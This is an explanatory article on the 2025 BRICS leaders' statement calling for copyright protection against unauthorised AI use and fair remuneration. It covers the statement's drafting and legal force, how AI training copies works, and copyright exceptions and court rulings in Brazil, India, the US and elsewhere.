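# The BRICS call for protection against unauthorised AI use of data and for fair payment

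## What Reuters reported, and the background to it

On 6 July 2025 Reuters reported that the leaders of BRICS, a group of large developing countries, would call for protections against the unauthorised use of artificial intelligence (AI). The protections were meant to curb excessive data collection and allow for fair payment. The leaders, meeting in Rio de Janeiro, adopted the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (the AI statement) the same day. In one paragraph of it, they ask for copyright protection against unauthorised AI use.

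*BRICS leaders to call for data protections against unauthorized AI use* (Paraguassu, 2025) is three sentences long. It reports the planned call, citing a draft statement that Reuters had seen, and adds that the leaders would spend part of Sunday on AI. As background, it notes that large technology firms, most of them in wealthy countries, have resisted paying copyright fees for the material on which they train AI models. It gives no further details of the draft and names no official or company. Reuters did not publish the draft, so outsiders know its contents only through this report.

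Reuters's wording is also loose. Read literally, the opening sentence is about people who use AI without permission, such as a clerk who uses a chatbot against office rules. The headline is closer to the intended meaning, and the adopted text makes clear that the leaders meant AI use of other people's works. Reuters mentions copyright only in the background remark about technology firms, so a reader that day could not tell whether the word was in the draft or the reporter had added it as context. The adopted text does include the word.

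Drafts can change, but at least some of this summit's papers were nearly final by then. The day before, Bloomberg's *BRICS Set to Condemn Trade-Distorting Tariffs in Swipe at Trump* (2025) quoted a passage on tariffs from a draft summit statement. The same words appear in BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the general declaration the leaders issued on 6 July (the Rio Declaration). The AI draft can't be checked in the same way because there is no quotation from it to compare, but each element that Reuters reported has a counterpart in the adopted paragraph.

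In *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, written for Brazil's public news agency, Cardoso (2025) dated the AI statement to Sunday evening. It was the first of three texts from the summit; the others covered climate finance and health. Some accounts give the wrong day. In *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, on the summit's official website, D'Auria called 6 July a Saturday, and Africanews' *BRICS call for IMF reform fairer AI governance* (2025) placed the AI session on Monday.

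### The countries behind the call

BRICS began as a label for investors. Jim O'Neill, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, coined "BRIC" in 2001 for Brazil, Russia, India and China, according to BRICS Brasil's *After all, what is the BRICS?* The four countries' foreign ministers first met as a group in 2006, and their leaders in 2009. The name became BRICS when South Africa joined in 2011. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined at the start of 2024, and Indonesia in January 2025, bringing the number of undisputed members to ten.

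Saudi Arabia's membership is unclear. BRICS leaders invited it in 2023, along with Argentina, which declined. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US research institute, Saudi Arabia neither accepted nor declined. When the deadline for a reply came on 1 January 2024, Russian President Vladimir Putin, who was taking over the BRICS chair, listed it among the new members, and Saudi state television also announced that it had joined. Saudi media then removed every official mention of this, and two weeks later a Saudi minister said the government was still considering the invitation.

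It was in much the same position in 2025. In May two people with direct knowledge of Saudi policy told Reuters that the kingdom had still not joined, in a story that ran as TimesLIVE's *Saudi Arabia sits on fence over Brics with eye on vital ties* (2025). One of them, and a diplomat, put this down to fear of angering the United States during negotiations. It nonetheless took part in the Rio summit, as CFR's *The BRICS Summit 2025* records. Brazil, in the chair, counted it in. The confusion is visible on the chair's own website, where BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS* opens with "ten countries" and goes on to name eleven. As late as August 2026 a Saudi newspaper left its own country off the list, in Arab News' *India’s BRICS presidency faces serious challenges* (2026). The safest description of July 2025 is ten members, plus a Saudi Arabia that attended and that the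 chair listed as an eleventh. (Arab News and Africanews both date Indonesia's entry to 2024, a year too early.)

Including Saudi Arabia, the group had 39% of the world economy and 48.5% of the world's population, according to MercoPress' *IMF and WB “a reversed Marshall Plan” says Lula* (2025). It also had ten partner countries, a category its leaders created in 2024: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners attend summits and may endorse the final documents, but they cannot vote.

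BRICS has no founding treaty, no budget of its own and no permanent secretariat, and the Brazilian chair's website describes it as a forum, not an international organisation. The chair passes to another member each 1 January, in the order of the letters in the name. The member holding it chooses the year's priorities, organises the meetings and pays for them. Brazil held the chair in 2025. India took over in 2026 and hosted the next summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September (Basu, 2026, *BRICS at 20 and what the 18th Summit is about*).

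Members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can hold up a text. When the foreign ministers met in Rio in April, ten weeks before the summit, they could not agree on a joint communiqué, so Brazil issued the text in its own name as chair. A footnote in that document, BRICS's *Declaração da Presidência da Reunião de Ministros das Relações Exteriores/Relações Internacionais* (2025), records that Egypt and Ethiopia objected to parts of paragraph 8, on reform of the United Nations. The paragraph included support for Brazil's and India's wish for a larger role in the Security Council. By July the negotiators had agreed on wording for the Rio Declaration that attributes this support only to China and Russia. *Life After Expansion* (2025), from the South African research institute SAIIA, describes the consensus rule as well suited to five like-minded members but difficult to sustain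 with ten.

The AI statement has no such footnote. The leaders issued it on behalf of them all, including China's, whose country has large AI developers. A duty to pay would therefore affect more of the industry than the firms in wealthy nations that Reuters mentioned.

### Why Brazil raised AI

D'Auria's *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio for more inclusive and sustainable* calls 2025 the first year in which AI governance had a prominent place on the BRICS agenda. Brazil put it there as one of six priorities, which also included health, trade and finance, and climate change, according to *Nota Conceitual* (2025), a briefing from the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Brazil's parliament.

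President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva explained the choice on 26 February 2025 to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate on the leaders' behalf. In *Speech by President Lula at the opening of the First Meeting*, he said AI must not become "the monopoly of a few countries and a few companies". He argued that any attempt at economic development now involves AI, so distributing it unequally would sideline poorer countries. He wanted governments back at the centre of the debate, under the auspices of the United Nations, and he wanted the public interest and "digital sovereignty" to come before "corporate greed". He also announced that Brazil would propose a leaders' declaration on AI. By early June he was telling audiences that the lack of common rules benefited only large corporations, according to TASS's *BRICS summit to adopt world's first declaration on AI governance*.

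Lula opened the summit's session on AI, but spent much of his speech on other subjects. He accused the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank of running a Marshall Plan in reverse, in which poorer economies finance richer ones, and complained of the paralysis of the World Trade Organization. On AI, he called the new statement a "clear and unequivocal message" that new technologies must operate under fair and inclusive governance. According to MercoPress, he said that a handful of countries must not keep AI to themselves and that billionaires must not use it to manipulate people. He added that progress was impossible without the private sector and civil society.

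The official English account has "millionaires" at that point, which looks like a translation error. *Lula defende reforma da OMC* (Lima, 2025) has *bilionários* in Portuguese, and Lula had just told the same audience that three thousand billionaires had gained 6.5 trillion dollars since 2015.

Lula did not mention copyright in February, and these press accounts of his July speech include no remarks on copyright or payment to authors. His theme was who controls AI and who gets to use it. The adopted text nevertheless had a passage on remuneration. Payment for works fits Lula's theme well enough, since it would move some money from the companies that build models to the people whose material they use, but he did not present the subject that way.

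### How developers train a model, and which laws apply

The leaders did not define the legal terms they used in the AI statement, and national laws differ in detail. The definitions below are the usual ones.

A work is a piece of original expression, such as a novel, a news article, a photograph, a song or a computer program. Copyright is the right to control the copying, adaptation and public distribution of a work for a limited time. It covers how something is expressed, not the underlying facts or ideas, and normally belongs first to the author or the author's employer. Related rights are similar but usually narrower rights for performers, record producers and broadcasters, who bring works to the public. Authors and performers often sign their rights over to a publisher or a record label, and whoever holds the rights is the rightsholder. A licence is the rightsholder's permission to do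 something the right would otherwise forbid, usually on conditions and often for money.

Personal data is a separate idea. It means any information about a person who can be identified from it, either alone or combined with other information. Examples include a name, a home address, a face or a note in a medical file. Data-protection law can apply even if nobody created anything original, and regardless of who owns the page where the information appears.

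Copyright and data-protection law can both apply at several points in the making of an AI model. The developer of a language model, the kind of AI that produces text, begins by collecting material. Programs called crawlers visit web pages and download their contents. The developer may add books, articles and computer code from other collections, some of it under licence, and sometimes what customers have typed into its products. Downloading a page makes a copy of it, and copyright controls copying, so the developer may need a licence from this first stage unless national law contains an exception. Data-protection law can apply from the same stage, because web pages contain many names, opinions and photographs of people, and many countries regulate the collection of such details.

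The developer then turns the collected material into a dataset that a computer can process. Software removes menus, advertisements, duplicates and poor pages, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, making more copies in the process. The copies may stay on the developer's servers for years or pass to other developers who train on the same dataset, and each new holder needs its own legal ground for keeping the works and the personal details in them.

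Training then begins. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are more or less random at first. The training software feeds in a stretch of text from the dataset, such as "the capital of Brazil is", and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gives "Brasília" 2%. The software checks which token actually follows and computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The error is about 3.9 at 2% and about 0.01 at 99%. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next stretch. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can predict text well enough to write it. Developers of image and music models use different kinds of prediction, but they also adjust weights to reduce an error measured against examples.

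Most pages in a dataset change a model's weights only slightly, but the model can reproduce some passages almost word for word, especially those that recur often in the dataset. Lawyers therefore argue over whether the weights themselves count as a copy, and courts have reached different answers. Memorised personal details cause a related problem, because a developer can delete a telephone number from a dataset, but a trained model has no single entry for it to erase.

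Both laws can also apply when the model is used. An answer may too closely resemble a protected song lyric, or it may contain a false statement about a real person. Many chatbots also search the web while they compose an answer, making new copies of articles without any training. "AI use" of a work therefore covers more than the training that Reuters mentioned.

Copyright and data protection law can both apply to a single page, protecting different people. If a newspaper prints an interview with a nurse, the newspaper will usually hold the copyright in the article, while the details of her life are her personal data. A developer with a licence from the newspaper would still have to respect the nurse's rights, and her consent would not entitle it to copy the article. The leaders addressed both interests in one sentence of their AI statement.

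## What the adopted text says and what force it has

The copyright passage consists of a heading and three sentences, 91 words in all. It appears in the AI statement's part on markets, data and access to technology, just before a paragraph supporting open-source development. In the heading, the leaders call for a balanced approach to intellectual property and the public interest. Intellectual property includes copyright and other rights, such as patents and trade marks.

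### The passage, clause by clause

The BRICS leaders begin, "We need a balance between proprietary rights, transparency, and accountability". Copyright policy usually balances an owner's rights against the public's interest in reading, teaching from or building on a work. The leaders instead balance proprietary rights against transparency and accountability, which makes more sense given that AI developers have proprietary rights too. A developer may treat its list of training material as a trade secret, which makes it harder for a novelist to find out whether her book is on the list and then assert her own rights. The leaders do not say whose rights they mean, so both developers and copyright owners can quote the sentence in their favour.

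The balance is meant to serve the public interest, the transfer of technology between countries, and compliance with the law. Technology transfer can conflict with strong intellectual property rights, because poorer countries usually want technology on easier terms than its owners would choose. A government that preferred loose copyright rules for its own AI industry could cite the reference to technology transfer.

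In one Brazilian report, Cardoso quoted this sentence to illustrate the leaders' concern about copyright but did not mention payment. In another, on the summit's website, D'Auria described the AI statement without mentioning copyright or payment.

In the next sentence, the leaders make the call that Reuters reported. They write that "appropriate protection" of intellectual property, and above all of "copyright against unauthorized AI use", "must be in place". "Must" is a firm word, but they name nobody who has to act. They probably had lawmakers in mind, since they write in the introduction that the guidelines "should be applied through either domestic or applicable international frameworks". In that case, a developer would owe nothing until a legislature passed a law. A government could also reply that its copyright act already provides the protection, because "appropriate" lets each country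 decide how much is enough.

"Unauthorized" is also ambiguous, because the leaders do not say whose permission counts. The owner of a work can authorise a use, and so can a legislature, by writing an exception into copyright law. If a country's law let developers copy published works freely for training, such copying would be authorised there, and its government could endorse the passage without changing anything. The leaders also do not distinguish between the stages of AI use, so it is unclear whether they want the same protection when a developer collects works, trains on them or lets a chatbot quote them.

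The stated purposes of the protection are to prevent "exploitative data extraction" and "violation of privacy". Copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy. It does not cover facts, so a patient cannot use it to keep her diagnosis out of a dataset. It can even work against her if a company owns the text containing her diagnosis and licenses it to a developer. The leaders seem to have known the difference, because two paragraphs earlier they list privacy, personal data and intellectual property as separate matters. The drafters most likely combined two concerns in one sentence.

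Payment comes last, in the phrase "allowing for fair remuneration mechanisms". This wording leaves room for payment but does not require it. The leaders do not say who would pay, who would be paid, or how to judge fairness. The plural "mechanisms" also leaves the form of payment open. A country could leave room for payment by giving authors the right to refuse use of their works and letting them bargain, even if most never got a contract. It could also create a statutory licence, under which anyone may use the works in return for payment and rightsholders cannot refuse.

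The call is hardest to apply to a country whose law lets developers copy everything without paying. Such a law would leave little room for fair remuneration, but the government could still answer that the copying is authorised and that the leaders asked for protection only against unauthorised use. The wording does not rule out that answer, though accepting it would deprive the sentence of most of its meaning.

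In the closing sentence, the leaders write that safeguards "must ensure accountability and compliance with relevant legislation", and they also mention transparency about a model's "inputs" and outputs. "Inputs" might mean the training material or what a user types into the model. Authors need to know about the training material, because without that information they can hardly prove that anyone used their work. The leaders do not say whether a developer should publish a list of works or only a general summary. It is also uncertain whether they meant transparency as a new requirement or as one example of what existing legislation may contain. If it is only an example, a country with no transparency law would not have to do anything.

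### The draft and the final text

Paraguassu's paraphrase follows the remuneration sentence closely. It covers protection against unauthorised use first, then something to be avoided in the handling of data, then mechanisms for payment. A news agency would be unlikely to choose the word "mechanisms" unless it was already in the draft.

The headline's phrase "data protections" could mislead readers by suggesting a privacy initiative. In the adopted text, the leaders mainly want protection for copyright.

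The other difference is that Reuters's report refers to "excessive" data collection, while the AI statement refers to "exploitative" data extraction. Collection is excessive when a developer takes more data than it needs, and exploitative when it takes something valuable and gives too little in return. Copying a few hours of recorded folk songs without contacting the singers might be exploitative but would hardly be excessive. The remedy for excess is to collect less, whereas fairer terms, including payment, can remedy exploitation, so "exploitative" better suits a sentence that ends with remuneration.

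The draft is unpublished, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the delegations changed the word or Reuters simplified it. The second seems more likely, because "fair payment" for "fair remuneration" is a similar simplification. Reuters also didn't mention privacy or transparency, but its story was only three sentences long, so this is weak evidence that the draft omitted them.

### Where the wording came from

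An earlier BRICS text, which is public, has similar language. The group's culture ministers met in Brasília on 26 May 2025, six weeks before the summit, and BRICS (2025) published the *Declaration of the X BRICS Ministers of Culture Meeting*. Molina, writing for the Brazilian chair's website, calls it the "Brasilia Declaration". The declaration's first chapter covers the creative economy, copyright and AI together.

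In paragraph 1.4 the ministers call for AI that respects intellectual property, national law and human rights, among other things. In paragraph 1.5, which is more specific, they stress the need for BRICS states to exchange experience on "remunerating or licensing" protected content in the "mining, training and development of AI systems". Mining here means the automated analysis of large collections of works, which normally involves copying them. In paragraph 1.6 the ministers ask for a digital environment that "fairly remunerates creators, artists, authors and other rightsholders", a request that would apply to music streaming as well as AI.

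The ministers were more exact than the leaders. They named mining and training as the activities that concerned them, and they included related rights. They also distinguished licensing, where the owner gives permission first, from remuneration, which an owner can receive without having been asked. But they asked governments only to exchange information and views. The leaders replaced that request with "must be in place" and dropped most of the detail. They replaced mining and training with "AI use" and covered related rights only under the general heading of intellectual property.

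In paragraph 1.7 the ministers also asked that the training data of all AI models include and protect linguistic and cultural diversity. So they wanted their languages and cultures to be in the datasets and creators to be paid for it, rather than wanting developers to leave their countries' works out.

No public document shows that the leaders' negotiators borrowed from the culture ministers, so the link is an inference from dates and vocabulary. A third text, the BRICS Parliamentary Forum's *Joint Declaration* (2025), supports this inference. Members of BRICS parliaments met in Brasília on 4 and 5 June and asked the forum's presidency to pass their conclusions on to the leaders. Their declaration has a separate chapter on AI and encourages countries to share good practice on protecting intellectual property, but it does not mention paying authors, so payment was evidently not standard wording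 in BRICS texts on AI that spring.

Brazilian culture officials had been working on the subject for longer. In August 2024, when Brazil chaired the G20 group of large economies, a seminar on the creative economy in Rio included two panels on digital remuneration and AI regulation. Marcos Souza, the culture ministry's secretary for copyright, told the organisers that the problem affected every country, according to OEI (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries. The culture officials' interest in payment may explain why the statement included a clause on it, although Lula had presented the statement as a matter of access and control.

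### What the Rio Declaration adds

The BRICS leaders also address AI in several of the 126 paragraphs of the Rio Declaration. They underline the significance of the AI statement in paragraph 4 and restate its opening in paragraph 16, where they add that international collaboration on AI should be "in accordance with sovereign laws". Neither paragraph mentions copyright.

Paragraph 77, on intellectual property, addresses that subject. The leaders recognise "the importance of collaborating on promoting respect" for such rights in the digital environment, "including for artificial intelligence training purposes", and they mention "fair remuneration to right holders". This is clearer than the copyright passage in the AI statement because it explicitly mentions training and identifies who should receive the money. But if a novelist has signed her rights over to a publisher, the payment may go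 to the publisher, and the leaders do not say whether she should get a share.

Paragraph 77 is weaker in other respects. The leaders recognise the importance of collaborating on promoting respect, but they do not require anyone to pay. They also add the condition "while respecting the needs and priorities of developing countries", which a government could use to excuse its own start-ups or universities from payment.

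The only practical work that paragraph describes is cooperation between national intellectual property offices. It covers eight areas, including raising awareness and training examiners, who decide on applications for patents, trade marks and designs. Copyright arises without any application, so a network built around examination is not an obvious way to pay writers and musicians.

Paragraph 66, on data governance, contains a different idea of payment. The leaders want a framework under which developing countries and their people would share in the "monetary and non-monetary benefits of data". Under this approach, people could have a claim because the data came from them or their country, whether or not anyone holds a copyright in it. A farmer whose soil measurements help train a crop model has no copyrighted work to license, but might still receive a share of the benefits. The leaders do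 not connect this idea with paying rightsholders or explain how to calculate the shares.

The rest of the adopted text contains little for authors. In paragraph 114 the leaders discuss AI and employment, including job losses, but not pay for creative work. In paragraph 110 they take up the culture ministers' plan for a BRICS platform on creative industries but leave out the ministers' request to exchange experience on remuneration.

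### Is any of it binding?

A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that they intend to be binding under international law. Whether a document is a treaty does not depend on its title. In 1978, in a case between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean Sea, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a joint communiqué could be a binding agreement. But it found, from the wording and circumstances of the communiqué in that case, that the two governments had not committed themselves to bring their dispute to the court.

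By the same test, the AI statement is clearly a political declaration, adopted by consensus. The leaders call its contents "a set of guidelines" that "should be applied" through other frameworks, and they end by saying they "remain open to revisiting" them. The statement has no clause on ratification or entry into force, which treaties normally have. It sets no deadline for legislation, creates no body to check on progress and provides no sanction for a country that does nothing. The same leaders asked for more in paragraph 41 of the Rio Declaration, where they urged all states to sign and ratify the United Nations convention against cybercrime.

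The chair's website makes the summit texts sound firmer than they are. In *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*, D'Auria writes that the leaders "signed" the AI statement and adopted 126 commitments in the Rio Declaration. The declaration has 126 paragraphs, but not all of them are commitments. In one, the leaders thank Brazil for its hospitality. BRICS Brasil's *BRICS Leaders' Declaration Condemns Wars and Calls for Reform of Global Governance* uses the more careful verb "endorsed". The published AI statement bears no signatures, and signatures alone would not have turned guidelines into a treaty.

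The leaders also limited the guidelines to non-military AI. They would not cover an army that copied newspaper archives to train a translation system for its own use. It is unclear whether they would apply when a company sells the same model to civilians and soldiers.

Lawyers call texts like this soft law. *Политико-правовые аспекты сотрудничества стран БРИКС в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (Агоннуде, Глебов and Маслов, 2026), a Russian study of the politics and law of BRICS cooperation on AI, defines soft law as declarations, memoranda and codes without binding legal force. It finds that BRICS is trying to align principles and promote joint positions abroad, not to build a regulator above its members. It also finds a continuing gap between the group's declarations and working mechanisms of cooperation.

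Their explanation of how such different governments agree helps in reading the copyright passage. They use the philosopher John Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" to mean that the participants accept a common principle because each can interpret it to suit its own interests. By their account, China regulates AI strictly and emphasises controlling content, India keeps rules light to encourage start-ups, and Brazil tries to balance innovation with rights. Words such as "appropriate" and "fair" let all three endorse the same sentence, but an author can learn very little from their agreement about what any of them will do.

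The payment language also seems easy to overlook. Агоннуде and colleagues counted references to fairness in BRICS summit declarations. In the Rio Declaration, they found only one in a technological context, in a paragraph on women in the digital economy. They classified paragraph 77 under general uses, although it mentions fair remuneration and AI training in the same sentence.

The reference to "applicable international frameworks" adds little force to the statement. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, finds no unified or universally applicable international rules on AI governance. Copyright does have binding treaties, above all the Berne Convention of 1886, but they bind their member states regardless of the AI statement.

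Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa (2025) make a related criticism in *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*. Writing for the Brazilian organisation Data Privacy Brasil, they compare the AI statement with a declaration by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments concerned with online rights. The coalition named some tools, such as risk assessments and due diligence by companies, while BRICS put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance but did not specify how the work should be done. The same criticism applies to the copyright passage, where the leaders call for remuneration mechanisms without describing one or assigning anyone to design it.

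The leaders undertook to "coordinate efforts to promote our shared approaches to AI, including these guidelines" in international forums. Cardoso likewise expects the guidelines to shape a common position in talks with the rich countries that lead AI development. That gives the passage some diplomatic use. If a member's delegate argued against any payment to authors at a United Nations meeting, other members could remind him what his own leader had endorsed. That would be embarrassing but carry no legal penalty. The delegate could also reply that, in the AI statement, the leaders support every country's right to establish its own rules.

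### Could a Brazilian author sue on it?

Suppose a novelist in Recife finds out that a company has copied her books to train a chatbot. She has a copy of the AI statement and wants a court to order payment.

A private person in Brazil could not base a legal claim on the BRICS leaders' statement. It sets out guidelines for governments and gives private persons no rights against companies. Nor is it part of Brazilian law. Even a treaty takes effect in Brazil only after Congress approves it and the president ratifies it and promulgates it by decree, and the statement is not a treaty. Even if it were binding, a judge would have to decide what protection is appropriate, who should pay and how much, because the leaders left those questions open.

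Suing the Brazilian government for failing to set up a payment mechanism would be no more likely to succeed, because the leaders did not promise one or set a date. Another BRICS country could not take up her case within the group either, because BRICS has no court. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, by contrast, is a binding treaty under which one member can bring a formal complaint against another.

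An author suing an AI company in Brazil can rely on the country's copyright act, Law 9,610 of 1998, which requires her prior and express authorisation for the reproduction of her work, subject to listed exceptions. Whether AI training falls within any of those exceptions is a question of Brazilian law, and the BRICS leaders' statement does not settle it. Her lawyer might cite the statement as evidence of government policy, but the judge would be free to ignore it. The company's lawyer could also cite it, starting with its references to the need for balance and technology transfer.

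A new statute would help her more. The Câmara dos Deputados lists bill 2338/2023, on artificial intelligence, among cultural legislation and describes it as creating protection for rights. If Congress passed a law that gave authors a right to payment when AI is trained on their work, she could sue under that law without mentioning BRICS.

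## When AI use of a work is unauthorised

An AI developer's use of a work is unauthorised when copyright law reserves that kind of use to the rightsholder, the rightsholder has not given permission, and no legal exception covers it. Anyone may train a model on the novels of Machado de Assis, for example, because he died in 1908 and the copyright in them has expired. A developer with a newspaper's permission may use its articles in the ways their contract allows. A university that copies articles under a research exception acts lawfully even if the journalists who wrote them object.

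Training involves copying, and developers have contracts for only part of what they copy. Most disputes are therefore about whether a copyright exception covers the rest. The BRICS leaders left exceptions to national law, so copying the same article can be unauthorised in one member state and lawful in another.

### Permission, exceptions and opt-outs

Under the strictest rule, a developer needs permission for every protected work in the dataset. Few legislatures chose this rule with AI in mind. It usually applies because commercial training does not clearly fall within the exceptions in their copyright acts, which cover quotation, private study and similar purposes and mostly predate language models.

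Treaties limit the exceptions a legislature can add to copyright. Article 9 of the Berne Convention lets countries permit copying only "in certain special cases". The copying must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Lawyers call these conditions the three-step test.

Some legislatures have added a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission. The European Union has two, both in a 2019 directive. Research organisations and cultural institutions may mine works to which they have lawful access for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot stop them. Anyone else, including a company, may mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out. Japan amended its law in 2018 to allow copying for data analysis, among other purposes,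 provided the aim is not to enjoy what the work expresses. Rightsholders in Japan cannot opt out, but the exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm them.

An opt-out usually works through robots.txt, a small file on a website that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. A crawler can ignore the file, but in the EU a developer that ignores a valid opt-out loses the protection of the general exception. The file also doesn't cover copies of a work on other websites. In the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), in which an Indian news agency is suing the maker of ChatGPT, the agency pointed out that its subscribers also publish its articles, so blocking crawlers from its own site would not keep them away from the subscribers' sites. The judge replied that the subscribers could block them too, which is true but leaves the agency dependent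 on its customers. An opt-out also comes too late for models already trained.

A permission rule treats a rights holder's silence as refusal, while an opt-out rule treats it as consent. If a poet has never heard of crawlers and so has not objected to them, a developer can lawfully include her poems in a dataset only under the opt-out rule.

The United States has no specific exception for mining. Its judges apply fair use, a defence with four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Judges weigh these together and often ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not replace the original. Fair use is flexible enough to cover new technology, but a developer may have to go to court to find out whether it covers a particular use.

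Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative" and compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the authors produced little evidence of harm to their sales. But he thought similar copying would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books.

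The Third Circuit, an appeal court in Philadelphia, reached the opposite result on different facts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), issued on 29 September. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions on its Westlaw service. The judges called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found that the use was not fair, because ROSS had aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

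The Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Rightsholders hope to extend it to generative AI, and Madigan (2026) makes that case in the title of his Copyright Alliance article, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. But the judges distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so chatbot developers can still rely on the California rulings. Their defence is weakest where their chatbots compete with the works they copied. A chatbot that replaced a particular news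 service would look more like ROSS's product than one that helps people write emails.

India, South Africa and several other countries with British legal roots use fair dealing, which is written more narrowly than fair use. A judge considers whether a use is fair only if it serves a purpose listed in the statute, such as research or criticism.

### The law in seven BRICS countries

| Country | Main texts | Commercial training without permission |
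|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Law 9,610 of 1998 | No exception written for it; a pending bill would let rightsholders forbid it |
| India | Copyright Act 1957, section 52 | Lawful according to an interim ruling, now under appeal |
| China | Copyright Law as amended in 2020; generative AI measures of 2023 | Unsettled |
| Russia | Civil Code, Part Four | No exception written for it |
| South Africa | Copyright Act 1978, section 12 | Depends on how judges read "research"; an amendment bill would add fair use |
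| Indonesia | Law 28 of 2014 | No exception written for it; a conditional one for research |
| United Arab Emirates | Federal Decree-Law 38 of 2021 | No exception written for it |

### Brazil

Brazil's Law 9,610 is among the stricter copyright acts in BRICS. Article 29 requires the author's permission to reproduce a work, store it in a computer, include it in a database, or use it in any way yet to be invented. The exceptions in Article 46 are mostly small: short extracts for private use, quotation for study or criticism, and extracts within a new work. Copying whole websites to train a commercial model resembles none of them.

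A developer's one argument rests on a 2011 decision in which the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for ordinary federal law, treated the statutory list as a set of examples and read it in the light of constitutional rights and the three-step test. The developer could ask a judge to recognise training as a further example. The Ministry of Culture rejects this argument, stating in slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados that Brazil has no fair use and that text and data mining fails two of the three steps. A court need not agree with the ministry, which speaks for the creative sector within the government.

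Bill 2338/2023 would replace this argument with specific rules. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024). A committee had first considered 197 amendments, as a speaker recalled in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). The bill then went to the Câmara, where it remained in July 2026. At that time, the lawyers' institute IAB Nacional was examining the possibility that deputies would remove the entire copyright section (*Indicação 76/2026*, 2026).

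That section, Articles 62 to 66, distinguishes between users. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* describes the Senate rapporteur's version, under which research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives, libraries and educational institutions could mine works without permission if they had obtained the works legitimately and had no commercial aim. They could use only as much as they needed, could not have republishing the works as their main purpose, and could not unjustifiably harm the rightsholders' economic interests. In all other cases, including commercial training, rightsholders could forbid the use of their works. The bill also provides for payment.

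A document submitted to the Câmara dos Deputados argues that the exception is too generous. The list of beneficiaries it quotes no longer includes journalism, but it still objects that so many institutions could use works on such a scale that the rule goes beyond the "special cases" that the Berne Convention allows. The objection has some force for a large university, but less for a municipal archive that wants to index its own newspapers.

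The power to forbid is an opt-out, and slides on the Senado Federal website present it as a welcome source of bargaining power. For example, a newspaper that can withdraw its archive can ask for a better price. But the opt-out may be a concession compared with the current act, Law 9,610, which requires a developer to get permission first. A right to forbid suggests that the developer may begin unless the author objects. Authors would gain a clearer claim to payment but could lose some control.

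### India

India's Copyright Act permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research", for criticism or review, and for reporting current events. In November 2024 the news agency ANI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had copied ANI's articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. ANI also asked for an interim injunction, an order restraining OpenAI until the trial. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction and held provisionally that neither the training nor the answers infringed ANI's copyright.

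OpenAI admitted that it stores articles at least temporarily during training. *From CCH to ChatGPT* (Geist, 2026) explains that even a temporary electronic copy is a reproduction under Indian law, and that OpenAI therefore needed a copyright exception.

Bansal first considered the purpose of the copying. He rejected ANI's argument that a company working for profit could not rely on the clause, because Parliament had limited several neighbouring exceptions to non-commercial use but not this one. He held that a company's use can be "private", and that OpenAI's was, since only the models had access to the stored text. He also read "research" to include machine learning, although Parliament last amended the clause in 2012. He relied on a Supreme Court decision that admitted expert evidence on typewriting under an act of 1872, when typewriters were practically unknown.

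On fairness, he then asked whether OpenAI had used the articles only for training, whether it competed with ANI or damaged its business, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. He answered each question in OpenAI's favour. In his view, ChatGPT offers short summaries with links, among many other functions, and does not substitute for a news agency. ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue.

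The facts also weakened ANI's case. It relied on 14 articles from August and September 2024, but OpenAI had stopped collecting training data for the models in question by April 2024, so ChatGPT could not have memorised those articles. If ChatGPT used them at all, it probably found them through web search, which ANI's original claim did not cover. Bansal still considered the training question because OpenAI admitted storing other ANI articles.

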